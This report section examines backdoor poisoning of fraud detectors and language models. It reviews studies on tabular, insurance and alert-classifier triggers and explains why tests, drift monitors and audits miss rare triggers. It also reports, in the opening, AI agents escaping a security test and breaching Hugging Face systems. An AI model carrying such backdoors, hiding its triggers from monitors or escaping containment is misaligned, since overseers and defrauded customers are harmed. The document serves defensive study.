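Zeng and colleagues recount a demonstration that used a real distribution channel. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited the language model GPT-J-6B to state a chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal security test and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. This makes tampering at a hub more plausible, but the break-in alone is not evidence that anyone altered a model.

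News of a "malicious model" can also refer to malicious code inside the model's files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such code, which malware scanners look for, from behaviour that training has put into the weights. An attack using malicious code could be a serious supply-chain incident without involving a backdoor of the kind described here.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak reassurance for fraud teams, because a backdoored fraud detector leaves only a missed fraud, while a coding agent that runs a strange command may leave a record of it. The missed fraud is hard to tell from an ordinary error, since even the hypothetical working detector from the first section misses nearly one fraud in five without any backdoor.

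## Experiments on transaction data and alert classifiers

Most of the evidence on backdoors so far comes from images and general text. The experiments closest to bank fraud detection use tables of records or short security alerts. Few of them test a trigger that makes fraud look legitimate, which is what a thief would want most, and those that do give much weaker results than the headline success rates suggest.

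### One altered field in a table

In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023), Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues developed an attack called Tabdoor, which changes one to three fields in some of the training rows and gives those rows the target label. They tested it on three transformers for tables (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer), XGBoost (a popular gradient-boosting program) and DeepFM (another neural network).

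None of their four datasets concerns fraud. Three cover forest types, particle collisions and astronomical objects, and the fourth, Loan, contains 589,000 lending records. For Loan, the researchers imagine an attacker who applies for a loan and wants to look able to repay it. The models without a backdoor classified only 66% to 67% of the Loan records correctly.

The simplest trigger set one field above its normal maximum by 10% of the field's range. With 3% of the rows poisoned, the trigger worked almost every time on the transformers, regardless of which numerical field carried it, with one exception. Clean accuracy barely changed. Some combinations of model and dataset needed far fewer poisoned rows. On the forest data, TabNet learned the trigger from 37 mislabeled rows (0.01% of the training set), or from about 121 correctly labeled rows.

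Anyone who inspected the data could find such an impossible value, so the researchers built a second trigger from ordinary values. They took the most common value in each of three important fields and checked that no clean row had all three. This trigger needed poisoning rates of up to 3%. On the loan data, every version of the attack succeeded 100% of the time against XGBoost, while the ordinary-value trigger's success rate against DeepFM varied from 81% to 99% over five runs.

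On the particle data, the ordinary-value trigger made even an unpoisoned model predict the target class in most cases, so a high success rate there is weak evidence that the poisoning had an effect.

### The European card payments

Three of the same researchers later tested triggers on real card fraud data. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) used five datasets, including the European card payments from the first section. The others cover forests, particles, census incomes and a bank's marketing campaign.

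CatBack's trigger is a fixed list of adjustments, one for each field. The attacker adds each adjustment to the matching value in a row and limits the result to the field's normal range. To find the adjustments, the attacker trains a clean model and searches for changes that make it predict the target label while keeping the rows close to common values. The attacker then picks training rows at random, adjusts them and gives them all the target label. XGBoost does not allow this kind of search, so the researchers designed the trigger on TabNet and used it to poison XGBoost's training data.

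The table gives their results on the card payments with 1% of the training data poisoned.

| Model | Target "legitimate": clean accuracy | Target "legitimate": attack success | Target "fraud": clean accuracy | Target "fraud": attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 99.95% | 99.86% | 99.95% | 99.99% |
| SAINT | 99.95% | 99.87% | 99.95% | 99.90% |
| TabNet | 99.85% | 99.98% | 99.93% | 99.71% |
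| XGBoost | 99.96% | 99.87% | 99.96% | 99.93% |

Only the second success column is good evidence of a backdoor, although both are close to perfect. Tajalli and colleagues use the looser definition of attack success, which counts all triggered inputs. Their inputs seem to have included genuine payments. If they had tested only frauds, a single failure among the dataset's 492 would have lowered the rate to 99.80%, so one test could not have produced 99.86%.

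A trigger that does nothing then scores almost as well, because 99.83% of the payments are genuine. A detector with 99.95% accuracy misclassifies 0.05% of payments, so it labels between 99.78% and 99.88% of payments legitimate, depending on whether its mistakes are false alarms or missed frauds. The rates for FT-Transformer and SAINT fall within this range, and XGBoost's rate is at the top of its own, slightly narrower range. One would expect these results if the trigger had no effect on frauds.

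TabNet's higher figure is no better as evidence. With 5% poisoning, it had a clean accuracy of 99.83% and an attack success rate of 100%. A program that never reports fraud would get the same scores, so the model may have stopped detecting fraud whether or not the trigger is present.

The attack's design also makes it a poor test of whether a backdoor can hide frauds. A random 1% of the payments contains only about five frauds, so when the target label is "legitimate", nearly all the poisoned rows already had that label. These rows teach a model little about the trigger, as the logistic-regression arithmetic showed.

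When the target label is "fraud", a high success rate is evidence that the trigger works, because a working detector would otherwise flag only about 0.2% of payments. The poisoned models flagged nearly all payments with the trigger. Part of this could be evasion, since the attacker chose the adjustments to fool an unpoisoned TabNet, and the main results give rates only for poisoned models. But a cruder trigger, random valid values in about 8% of the fields, succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on the same data. Random values would probably not make an unpoisoned model flag nearly every payment, so the models probably learned most of this behavior from the poison.

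The attack also worked on Google's AutoML service, which chooses and trains a model automatically. With 2% of the card data poisoned, the resulting model had a clean accuracy of 99.97% and flagged every triggered payment. The service gave no warning about the data. The attack still succeeded at least 99.39% of the time when the attacker had access to only a tenth of the card data.

These experiments show that a detector trained on real card payments can learn a trigger that raises false alarms. A saboteur could use it to get purchases refused or to overwhelm investigators. However, the poisoning would be conspicuous, because relabelling 1% of the payments as fraud would raise the share of frauds in the training data about sevenfold, from 0.17% to almost 1.2%.

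Fashoto, Olamijuwon and colleagues (2025) used the same European payments in *A Comparative Analysis of Backdoor and Label-Flipping Attacks*. They poisoned 5% of the fraudulent training examples and 15% of the legitimate ones, or tens of thousands of payments. They compared backdoor poisoning with random label flipping and with strategic flipping, in which the attacker chooses which labels to change. They tested the attacks on random forest, XGBoost and AdaBoost, which trains simple models in sequence and concentrates on the cases that earlier ones got wrong.

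Fashoto and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a detector ranks frauds above genuine payments across all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1. Random forest scored 0.89 under backdoor poisoning, and AdaBoost scored 0.62 under strategic label flipping. They conclude that random forest was the most robust model and that strategic flipping was the most damaging attack.

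This comparison suits label flipping better than backdoors, which are meant to leave ordinary performance intact. A score of 0.89 could mean that the model resisted the backdoor or that it learned it without visible damage. Only the attack success rate on triggered frauds, compared with the miss rate of an unpoisoned model, could distinguish these cases.

### Triggers meant to hide false insurance claims

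*Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (Kühlem, Otten and colleagues, 2024), a study at the German insurer Debeka, tested whether a backdoor could make fraudulent claims pass as legitimate. The researchers used real vehicle-insurance claims, 923 of them fraudulent and 14,497 legitimate. They trained gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network on 12,335 claims, then added up to 1,000 invented claims that carried a trigger and the label "legitimate".

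Each detector caught 88 of the 92 frauds in the test set but flagged nearly half of all the claims, so its accuracy was only about 58%. The researchers accepted this because they wanted a tool that preselects claims for staff to check.

They tried three triggers. One used fields that a fraudster could influence fairly easily, another used rare values such as an unusual make of car, and the third used only a few fields. To see whether a trigger worked, they kept its values fixed, varied the other fields in 20 test claims and checked whether the median fraud score fell below 0.5.

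The rare-value trigger worked best. After 40 identical copies of one claim, the neural network cleared that exact claim, but the trigger needed more than 200 copies to work reliably on the varied claims. The trees needed even more. Much of the effect came from the car's make, which appeared only three times in the original training data.

Two hundred identical claims would look very odd, so the researchers also varied the other fields in the poisoned claims. This weakened the attack. The trees did not learn any of the triggers, and the neural network did not reliably learn one even from 1,000 poisoned claims. The trigger built from easily influenced fields failed completely. Precision and recall stayed the same throughout because the attack mostly didn't work.

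The same approach was far more effective on a health-insurance model that predicted the cost of claims, where adding one poisoned record halved the model's prediction for that record. Kühlem and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference, including the number of fields, the size of the models and the fraud detectors' emphasis on recall. They found that a much more complex version of the tree-based fraud detector was far easier to poison.

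The emphasis on recall probably matters a good deal, because each fraud counted about 60 times as much as a legitimate claim in training the trees and 16 times as much in training the neural network. A poisoned claim labelled "legitimate" therefore carried little weight against the real frauds. Banks that weight or resample their data similarly could have some accidental protection against triggers that hide fraud. This would not protect them against triggers that raise false alarms, because those poisoned examples would be labelled "fraud" and get the extra weight themselves.

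### Poisoning without a planted trigger

Two other experiments also poison fraud detectors, but they test attacks that move the decision boundary, the line between what the model accepts and what it flags, without installing a trigger.

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues used real transfers from an Italian bank. The dataset they attacked has 475,767 transfers by 58,508 customers, and about 1% of the transfers are frauds, most of them synthetic. The researchers trained six detectors, including logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost, and retrained them every one or two weeks.

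The simulated attacker controls the accounts of 30 victims and has seen their past transfers. The attacker trains a substitute detector on another dataset, uses it to choose amounts and times that look normal for each victim, and submits the transfers. If the bank's detector misses a fraudulent transfer, the bank adds it to the training data as legitimate. The attacker then tries more and larger transfers. If the detector flags one, the bank blocks that victim's account.

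Over two months, an attacker with limited knowledge of the detector stole an average of €41,995 to €388,342, depending on the detector and strategy. The detectors eventually protected between 53% and 91% of the victims. Random forest was one of the hardest to exploit. An attacker who knew nothing about the system and used the greediest strategy took €65,107 from a bank using random forest and €349,876 from one using a support vector machine, a simpler classifier. An attacker who could copy the detector exactly was never caught and stole up to €1.03 million.

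In the attacks with limited knowledge, the missed transfers that served as poison made up only 0.011% to 0.024% of the dataset, or about 55 to 114 transfers. They shared no signal that could act as a trigger, so there is no attack success rate to compare with CatBack's. Another thief therefore had no trigger to copy, and the attacker had to keep imitating each victim.

It is unclear how much of the stolen money resulted from the poisoning. The attacker's strategy raises the amounts whenever earlier transfers succeed, so the thefts could grow even if the detector never changed. Retraining the detector every week or every two weeks gave similar results. Running the same attacker against a detector that never trains on the missed transfers would isolate the effect of poisoning.

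The second experiment, described in Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms*, concerns a model that predicts whether an online shop's customers will pay for their orders. The researchers generated a small artificial dataset, trained two simple models and calculated which extra orders would damage them most. Adding 100 poisoned orders reduced the accuracy of linear regression from 91.5% to 56%, where guessing would score 50%, and that of a support vector machine from 95% to 81.5%.

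These falls affect orders in general, so an ordinary test would reveal them. The article also describes a "backdoor" attack that needed only 21 poisoned orders for linear regression and 12 for the support vector machine. It defines a backdoor as an attack that forces wrong predictions on inputs the attacker has selected. The article mentions no added signal that would work on other orders, so the attack is closer to the poisoning aimed at one record described in an earlier section.

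### Alerts from a user called Alice

Language models can also sort alerts, and one experiment on security alerts appears to show a perfect backdoor. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a hypothetical security team that replaces its model with a fine-tuned version because it scores better on a benchmark. The team doesn't know that the new model dismisses every alert about a user named Alice.

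The researchers created 1,000 synthetic alerts about suspicious programs, 850 benign and 150 malicious, each with a user's name, a short text and a label. They also made 200 malicious alerts about Alice, all wrongly labelled benign. They added half of these to the original 1,000, making up 100 of the 1,100 alerts (9%) in the poisoned dataset, and used the other half to test the attack. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B to classify alerts as benign or malicious.

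| Model | Validation accuracy | Malicious alerts about Alice that the model cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, not fine-tuned | 18.0% | 0% |
| Qwen, not fine-tuned | 17.3% | 0% |
| Llama, clean fine-tuning | 96% | 20% |
| Qwen, clean fine-tuning | 86% | 71% |
| Llama, poisoned fine-tuning | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen, poisoned fine-tuning | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that poisoning created a reliable backdoor in models that were still about 4.5 times as accurate as the originals. But a model that classifies every alert as benign would also clear all of Alice's alerts, and it would score about 85% on data with this mix of labels, slightly better than the poisoned models did.

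The exact scores make this explanation more likely. Two poisoned models of different sizes and designs both scored 82.7%, which is 100% minus the untuned Qwen's 17.3%. This would happen if the untuned Qwen called every alert malicious and both poisoned models called every alert benign. All the validation scores also match whole numbers of alerts in a set of 150, although the split the paper describes would give 100. If 124 of the 150 alerts were benign and 26 were malicious, always answering "malicious" would score 17.3% and always answering "benign" would score 82.7%.

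On this reading, the 4.5-fold improvement compares one useless answer with another. The cleanly tuned Qwen was hardly better, since its 86% would be 129 of 150 alerts classified correctly, only five more than always answering "benign" would get. It also missed 71% of Alice's malicious alerts without any poisoning, so poisoning can account for at most the remaining 29 percentage points. The case for Llama is stronger, because it missed only 20% after clean fine-tuning. Poisoning clearly made Llama worse at catching Alice's malicious alerts, but the results do not show that the damage was limited to her alerts.

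The experiment lacks a control set of malicious alerts about other users. The simplest way to create one would be to replace Alice's name in the 100 test alerts with other names, then run both the poisoned and the cleanly tuned models on them. If the poisoned Llama caught about 80% of the renamed alerts, as its clean version did with Alice's, her name would be the trigger. If it cleared them all, the model would have no backdoor in the sense used here, because it would have stopped detecting malicious alerts altogether. The number of malicious alerts each model caught in the validation set would have largely shown whether the poisoned model still detected those about other users.

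The experiment is still a useful warning against choosing a model by accuracy alone. The researchers acknowledge that their alerts were much simpler than real ones. Even a convincing result would apply most directly to tools that read alerts as text, since a payment detector doesn't normally receive the customer's name as a word.

### What a fraudster would have to control

In Tabdoor and CatBack, the attacker edits the training table directly. A fraudster outside the bank can influence many of the fields only indirectly. In the Milan study, for instance, the bank calculates features such as the total sent to the same account over the past 30 days, so the fraudster would have to find real transfers that produce the chosen row, which is much harder than editing the table.

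Customers have particularly little control over the values in the European card data. To protect confidentiality, the publishers replaced 28 of the 30 fields with principal components, which are mathematical combinations of the original fields, so a shopper cannot choose their values directly. CatBack shows that a model can learn a trigger from a table, but it doesn't show that anyone could produce that trigger by making card purchases.

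Insurance claims have more fields for a person to fill in, but the insurer can check many of them. Kühlem and colleagues note that a false age can void a health-insurance contract. A trigger based on true facts helps only people for whom those facts are true. The insurer may also remove the trigger by accident while preparing the data. Kühlem and colleagues dropped features with little relation to fraud, which left 21 for their neural network, and deleting duplicates would stop an attack that relies on identical claims.

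A trigger that combines an ordinary amount, merchant and hour avoids most of these problems, since a customer can choose all three. It resembles the ordinary-value trigger in Tabdoor, but none of these studies tested such a combination in real payments as a way to hide fraud.

A fraudster cannot edit the bank's labels, but may be able to get the labels a backdoor needs more easily than it seems. Missed frauds can be wrongly labelled "legitimate", as in the Milan attack. In the online shop, a customer can turn an apparent fraud into a legitimate order by paying late. A cardholder's own purchase can also look fraudulent and be correctly labelled "legitimate" after the bank checks it. In the toy model, that example would teach the trigger as strongly as a mislabelled fraud with the same score. Banks therefore have reason to examine confirmed false alarms that share an unusual feature.

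The Milan simulation favors the attacker by assuming that only the detector can protect a victim. Real customers may notice missing money and report it, and the bank can then correct the labels before the next training run.

The attacker also has to get enough examples into the data. The Milan attacker with limited knowledge inserted at most 114 fraudulent transfers. CatBack's lowest poisoning rate corresponds to 2,848 card payments, 25 times as many, though the researchers did not test whether fewer would work. Only 37 rows of forest data were enough to backdoor TabNet, but the trigger was an impossible value and the rows were mislabeled. The closest evidence on triggers that hide fraud behind realistic values comes from the vehicle-insurance experiments, where even 1,000 varied claims were not enough.

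An outsider also can't easily tell when the backdoor is ready. Testing it means attempting a fraud, and the attacker may lose the account if the attempt fails. A failed attempt would not reliably show whether the model had learned the trigger, because hand-written rules could block the payment before the model's score is used.

Using a working backdoor on stolen cards tends to destroy it, because cardholders dispute the payments and the bank adds them to its data as frauds that carry the trigger. In the toy model from the previous section, about 40 such examples were enough to undo most of the backdoor's effect. The thief would be able to use the backdoor from the training run that installed it until the bank had received enough disputes and retrained. A false insurance claim has no cardholder to dispute it. If the insurer pays without noticing, the claim becomes another example labeled legitimate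 that carries the trigger, which strengthens the backdoor.

Retraining also gradually reduces the influence of old poison. In the Milan detectors, a six-month-old transfer has 37% of the weight of a new one. An attacker would have to keep adding poisoned examples to maintain the backdoor, and new frauds with correct labels would work against it.

In a related test, Tajalli and colleagues changed a quarter of the columns in the test data and in some of the training rows, then retrained the models. On the census data, TabNet's attack success rate fell from 97.1% in the original experiment to 19.4%, but SAINT's was 99.4%. On the forest data, the rates were 24.3% for TabNet and 91.5% for SAINT. Neither dataset concerns fraud, and the poisoned rows presumably stayed in the training data, so the results are better evidence of how well a trigger works on changed inputs than of whether it survives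 after the poisoned rows are removed.

An insider or an outside company that trains the model avoids most of these obstacles. They can edit rows after the bank has calculated the features, choose the labels and add the poison again before each training run. Kühlem and colleagues judge the risk from outsiders to be relatively low for insurers' internal models, but note that a dishonest broker or a single compromised branch could supply manipulated records.

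## Why standard evaluation misses a backdoor

A bank normally decides whether to use a detector by testing it on payments kept out of training. A backdoored detector can pass even if nobody tampers with the test or misreports the score.

### The argument behind a release test

The decision to release a detector rests on a short argument:

1. The test payments represent the payments that the detector will score in use.
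2. The detector does well on the test payments.
3. It will therefore do well in use.

Testing on a sample of payments works as long as nobody chooses future payments with the detector's weaknesses in mind. If the test payments and future payments come from the same population, the test score differs from later performance only by chance, and a larger test reduces the difference. Data drift makes the test payments less representative, but customers don't change their habits because a detector has a weak spot. An attacker, however, sends triggered payments because the detector fails on them. Even a test set that accurately represents last year's legitimate and fraudulent payments may contain no triggered payments, because the attacker can wait until the detector is released to start using the trigger.

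*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* illustrates this with a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and finds it accurate. The company then secretly tells each paying applicant how to change the last digits of the requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan. The bank's accuracy score is correct for the applicants it sampled, but it doesn't measure how the classifier treats those who paid for the advice.

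### How a few triggered payments affect the score

The unverified figures of 90% and 15% can serve as an illustration. If a share *q* of the payments carry the trigger, the earlier formula gives

measured accuracy = 0.90(1 − *q*) + 0.15*q* = 0.90 − 0.75*q*

With one triggered payment in 10,000, measured accuracy is 89.99%. A test on 10,000 payments has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points, so the score could easily vary by that much by chance. The fall exceeds two standard errors only when *q* reaches about 0.8%, or 80 triggered payments in the test set.

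| Share of payments with the trigger | Measured accuracy | Chance that 10,000 payments include at least one | Payments needed for a fall of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 89.25% | nearly 100% | 6,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 89.93% | nearly 100% | 640,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 89.99% | 63% | 64 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 89.999% | 9.5% | 6.4 billion |

Even these test sizes are optimistic, because they assume the bank knows that the detector would score exactly 90% without a backdoor.

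Recall is a better measure for fraud, but it depends on far fewer cases. A test set containing a fifth of the European card payments would include about 98 frauds. The hypothetical working detector catches 81.3% of frauds, with a standard error of 3.9 points on 98 cases. If a trigger hid every fraud that carried it, about ten of the 98 would need to carry it before recall fell by two standard errors.

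This arithmetic takes for granted that poisoning leaves ordinary performance alone. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* gives a bound that helps explain why it often does. Suppose *k* of *n* training examples are poisoned. Clean examples make up a share 1 − *k*/*n* of the data, so a model with a low average loss on the whole mixture cannot have a high loss on the clean part:

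loss on clean data ≤ loss on the mixture / (1 − *k*/*n*)

If 100 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, the divisor is 0.999, so the bound on the clean loss is only 0.1% higher than the loss on the mixture.

### The chance of meeting the trigger

A tester might hope to come across the trigger by accident. If a share *p* of ordinary payments contain it, the chance that a test of *n* payments includes at least one is

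1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 in 100,000 ordinary payments contains the trigger, a random test set of 10,000 payments has about a 9.5% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300,000 payments. If only the attacker ever produces the trigger, the chance is zero for a test set of any size drawn from ordinary payments.

When the target label is "legitimate", a test can reveal the backdoor only if it includes a fraud with the trigger, because "legitimate" is the right answer for a genuine payment anyway. If 0.17% of payments are frauds, and frauds are as likely as other payments to carry the trigger, a sample of 10,000 payments with a 9.5% chance of including the trigger at all has only a 0.017% chance of including it in a fraud. Even then, the tester would see a single missed fraud among the many that any detector misses.

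The attacker can lower *p* by combining ordinary values. If an amount, a merchant and an hour each occur in one payment in 50 and are independent, all three occur together in one payment in 125,000.

A rare trigger also tends to work better. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) finds that, among triggers of a given size, the most successful moves inputs in the direction where clean data thin out fastest. Attackers therefore have a reason to choose triggers that ordinary customers seldom produce.

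Triggers are also scarce in random samples from a language model itself. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers drew 512 unprompted outputs from a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one output related to the backdoor, and it was a plain question about a book title, which would not have activated it.

### Public benchmarks

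A bank that downloads a language model can run public benchmarks before fine-tuning it, but these measure general abilities, which backdoored models mostly keep. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and compared them with models fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. The backdoored models' average accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within roughly 2.5% of that of the clean models.

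Scores on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by up to 10%. Backdoors that stopped a model refusing harmful requests lowered the score, while those that made its tone negative raised it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that an unusual TruthfulQA score can be a sign of tampering. A bank would struggle to use this sign because, without the matched clean model, it wouldn't know what score to expect, and a higher score would look like an improvement. The shifts also came from backdoors that changed chatbots' refusals and tone. A backdoor that makes a classifier label fraud as legitimate might not affect the TruthfulQA score.

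### Recall by subgroup

Splitting recall by merchant type, country or amount can reveal a weakness that overall recall does not show. If a trigger is a single merchant code and the test set includes a few dozen frauds at that merchant, a recall of zero there would be easy to notice.

Combinations are much harder to check. Suppose a detector has 20 fields, each divided into ten bands. There are 200 single bands, 19,000 pairs of bands from different fields and 1.14 million triples. If the 492 frauds in the European data were spread evenly, each single band would contain about 49 and each pair about five, while only about half the triples would contain one. At an ordinary miss rate of 18.7%, a detector without a backdoor would miss all five frauds in about one of every 4,400 pairs. A bank could therefore expect about four such pairs among the 19,000 by chance, and it could not distinguish them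 from a trigger without more data.

If only the attacker uses the trigger, the test data contains no frauds with it, so the bank can't measure how many of them the model misses. The bank can write a trigger value into existing frauds and score them again, but only if it already suspects that value. One of the backdoors in *ToxScreen* makes a model write negatively about a particular famous person whenever that person comes up. Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest in their collection because someone who doesn't already suspect that person has no reason to test the name. The alerts about Alice pose the same problem, because a test on her name would have been easy but someone had to think of it first.

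### Random changes to the input

A tester could change known frauds at random and look for changes that make the detector clear them. This is more efficient than waiting for a triggered fraud to turn up, since the tester supplies both the fraud and the candidate trigger. But small random changes to the amount or time will rarely produce the specific combination of values that forms the trigger, and larger changes can alter the score for legitimate reasons. For example, moving a purchase from an unknown foreign shop to the customer's usual supermarket should make it look safer.

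The tester learns more by applying each candidate change to many frauds and looking for a change that gets nearly all of them past the model. Hughes and colleagues did this for text. They added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. They deliberately included the real trigger, which ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

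That required about 3.6 million model runs for a one-token trigger. Testing every ordered pair from the same list would take 86 billion. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* notes that, in general, finding a trigger by testing means guessing it. Microsoft distinguishes between testing for known behaviours, which is relatively easy, and guarding against unknown manipulation. A fraud team is in between, because it knows what bad behaviour to look for (a cleared fraud) but not what triggers it.

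Random changes do expose crude backdoors. In one *ToxScreen* classifier, based on Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens also changed the answer on harmful text from "unsafe" to "safe". Anyone who added a few stray words would have noticed a problem, but would not have learned what the trigger was.

In the most extreme case, no feasible amount of testing would reveal the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* gives a main construction whose trigger is a digital signature, a code that differs for each input and that only the holder of a secret key can compute. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is computationally infeasible for anyone without the key to find even one input on which the backdoored and original models disagree. The construction assumes that the attacker builds the model, and nobody has shown that a customer could install such a trigger by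 poisoning a bank's records.

### Monitoring after release

Once the bank deploys the detector, the attacker has to use the trigger where the bank can see it. This gives monitoring an advantage over any test before release, but monitoring is limited because some labels arrive late and others are missing.

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in a real system, only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. Until a card is blocked, the bank's records show a triggered fraud as an ordinary approved payment.

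Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this interval the blind period and tests what a bank can detect during it without labels. He introduced artificial changes into about 590,000 online transactions. The monitoring found every change to the distribution of the input fields, but it missed changes that left the fields looking the same and altered only their relation to fraud. A newly used trigger resembles the changes it missed, because it alters the fields of very few payments.

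The population stability index, a common drift measure, shows how little. It compares the earlier share *e* of payments in each band with the current share *a*, and adds up

(*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

over all bands. Banks often treat a total above 0.2 as a significant shift. If a merchant code goes from one payment in a million to one in 10,000, a hundredfold increase, it adds less than 0.0005. It would have to reach about 2% of all payments to pass the threshold by itself. A trigger made of common values would barely register in any single field.

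Some monitoring tools estimate accuracy from the detector's own probabilities. If the detector gives a payment a 1% chance of being fraud, the tool treats approving it as 99% likely to be correct. A backdoor makes those probabilities wrong for frauds that carry the trigger. If 100 triggered frauds each scored 1%, the tool would estimate 99 correct approvals when there were none.

Drift detectors that track actual errors have to wait for labels. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that the error estimate is merely out of date if the delay doesn't depend on the model or the label, but biased if the model's decision affects which labels arrive. Fraud detection has this bias even without a backdoor, and a trigger makes it worse by moving frauds from the flagged payments, which investigators label quickly, to the cleared ones.

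### Human review

Investigators usually don't see a triggered fraud, because they review the highest-scoring payments first and the trigger gives the fraudulent payment a low score. If they did see it, they might recognise it at once. Ordinary review is much better at exposing a trigger that raises scores, because investigators would see a run of genuine purchases with something in common.

Random audits of approved payments would help with triggers that hide fraud. Deng (2026) proposes them for a related reason in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, which proves that a bank cannot guarantee the current error rate of its automatic decisions from past labels alone. Any set of records is equally consistent with the bank having decided every payment still missing a label correctly or having decided them all wrongly. The bank therefore needs an assumption that links past audits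 to present risk.

An attacker can break that assumption by leaving the trigger unused until the audits have finished. Audits that continue while the attacker is using the trigger may catch it, depending on how many payments they cover. If staff audit 1% of approved payments, they have a 10% chance of checking at least one of ten triggered frauds. If they audit 20%, the chance is 89%.

Auditing that much takes a lot of staff time. In Deng's simulation on the European card payments, the method automated 67.4% of decisions, but staff still had to do reviews equal to 46.0% of all payments. Manual decisions accounted for 32.6%, and audits of about a fifth of the automated decisions accounted for the other 13.4%. Even when an audit catches a triggered fraud, it shows only that the model missed a fraud. Someone still has to compare several such cases and notice what they share.

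### Comparison with a second detector

A bank can train a second detector on data it trusts and compare the two on the same payments. This removes much of the sampling noise, because an easy or difficult batch of payments affects both detectors. However, the comparison can't reveal the backdoor if the test set doesn't contain the trigger.

Live traffic is more promising, because there the attacker supplies the triggered payments. Large payment processors already run candidate models in parallel with the current one before they switch, according to Solozobov. If a bank kept a trusted detector running alongside the main one after release, it could flag triggered frauds that the main one cleared. This could work even for a signature trigger, since the bank would not have to find the trigger.

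The two detectors would also disagree for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. If they disagreed on 0.2% of a million daily payments, staff would have 2,000 cases a day to explain. Staff could start with payments that the trusted detector scores very high and the main one very low. The method also needs a trusted detector that can catch the frauds in question, and a small bank may have bought its detector because it lacked the data to train one. If the bank trains both detectors on the same poisoned records, they may learn the same backdoor and agree.

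### When the test data are poisoned too

Researchers usually assume that the tester has clean data. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, for instance, assumes that the person checking a model has correctly labelled examples collected in-house. A bank that randomly splits its own records into training and test sets cannot assume its test set is clean, because any poison in the records ends up in both sets.

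Suppose a dataset of 100,000 payments includes 1,000 frauds that carry the trigger and are wrongly labeled "legitimate". If a random fifth of the data becomes the test set, it will contain about 200 of these frauds among its 20,000 payments. The backdoored detector clears all 200, which is scored as correct. An unpoisoned detector that flags 90% of them has 180 correct detections scored as false alarms. If the two detectors perform equally well on all other payments, the backdoored one's accuracy is 0.9 percentage points higher. Recall doesn't expose the problem either, because it is calculated only on payments labeled as fraud, and these 200 are labeled legitimate.

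The test set here contains plenty of triggered frauds, so their effect on the score is not diluted. Because these frauds are mislabeled, a bank that picks the candidate with the best score would pick the backdoored one. This is a calculation, not an experimental result. Testing on later months helps only if the attacker stopped adding poison before then.

Fresh labels are a better remedy. Mislabelled frauds make up 1% of the test set, so if investigators independently rechecked 300 random payments, they would have a 95% chance of including at least one. It is less certain that they could still recognise it as fraud months later. Rechecking labels would not reveal correct-label poison.

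### Triggers that leak

So far we have assumed that the backdoor activates whenever the trigger is present and never otherwise. Many real backdoors also activate on some inputs that don't contain the exact trigger, which gives a tester more chances to find them by accident.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to produce a fixed hostile sentence in response to a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. They tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the small model gemma-3-270m, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size.

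A backdoor can also leak to inputs related in meaning to the trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a trigger made of various ways of referring to Joe Biden. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which were not in the poisoned data, activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words worked for each attack tested, and that the trigger's position made little difference.

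That conflicts with the film-review experiments described earlier, in which the trigger's wording and position both mattered a good deal. Part of the trigger still had some effect in those experiments. The table shows how often negative reviews were classified as positive when Raghuram and colleagues placed the trigger "tell me seriously", or only its last word, at the end.

| Reviews | Poisoned model, full trigger | Poisoned model, "seriously" | Unpoisoned model |
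|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (films) | 99.2% | 20.9% | 9.9% |
| IMDB (films) | 72.9% | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 85.0% | 11.7% | 3.0% |
| Amazon (products) | 77.5% | 10.3% | 3.7% |

The single word "seriously" made mistakes two to four times as common as in the unpoisoned model. A tester could detect this by comparing reviews with and without the word, but the extra mistakes would hardly affect the overall score unless the word was common.

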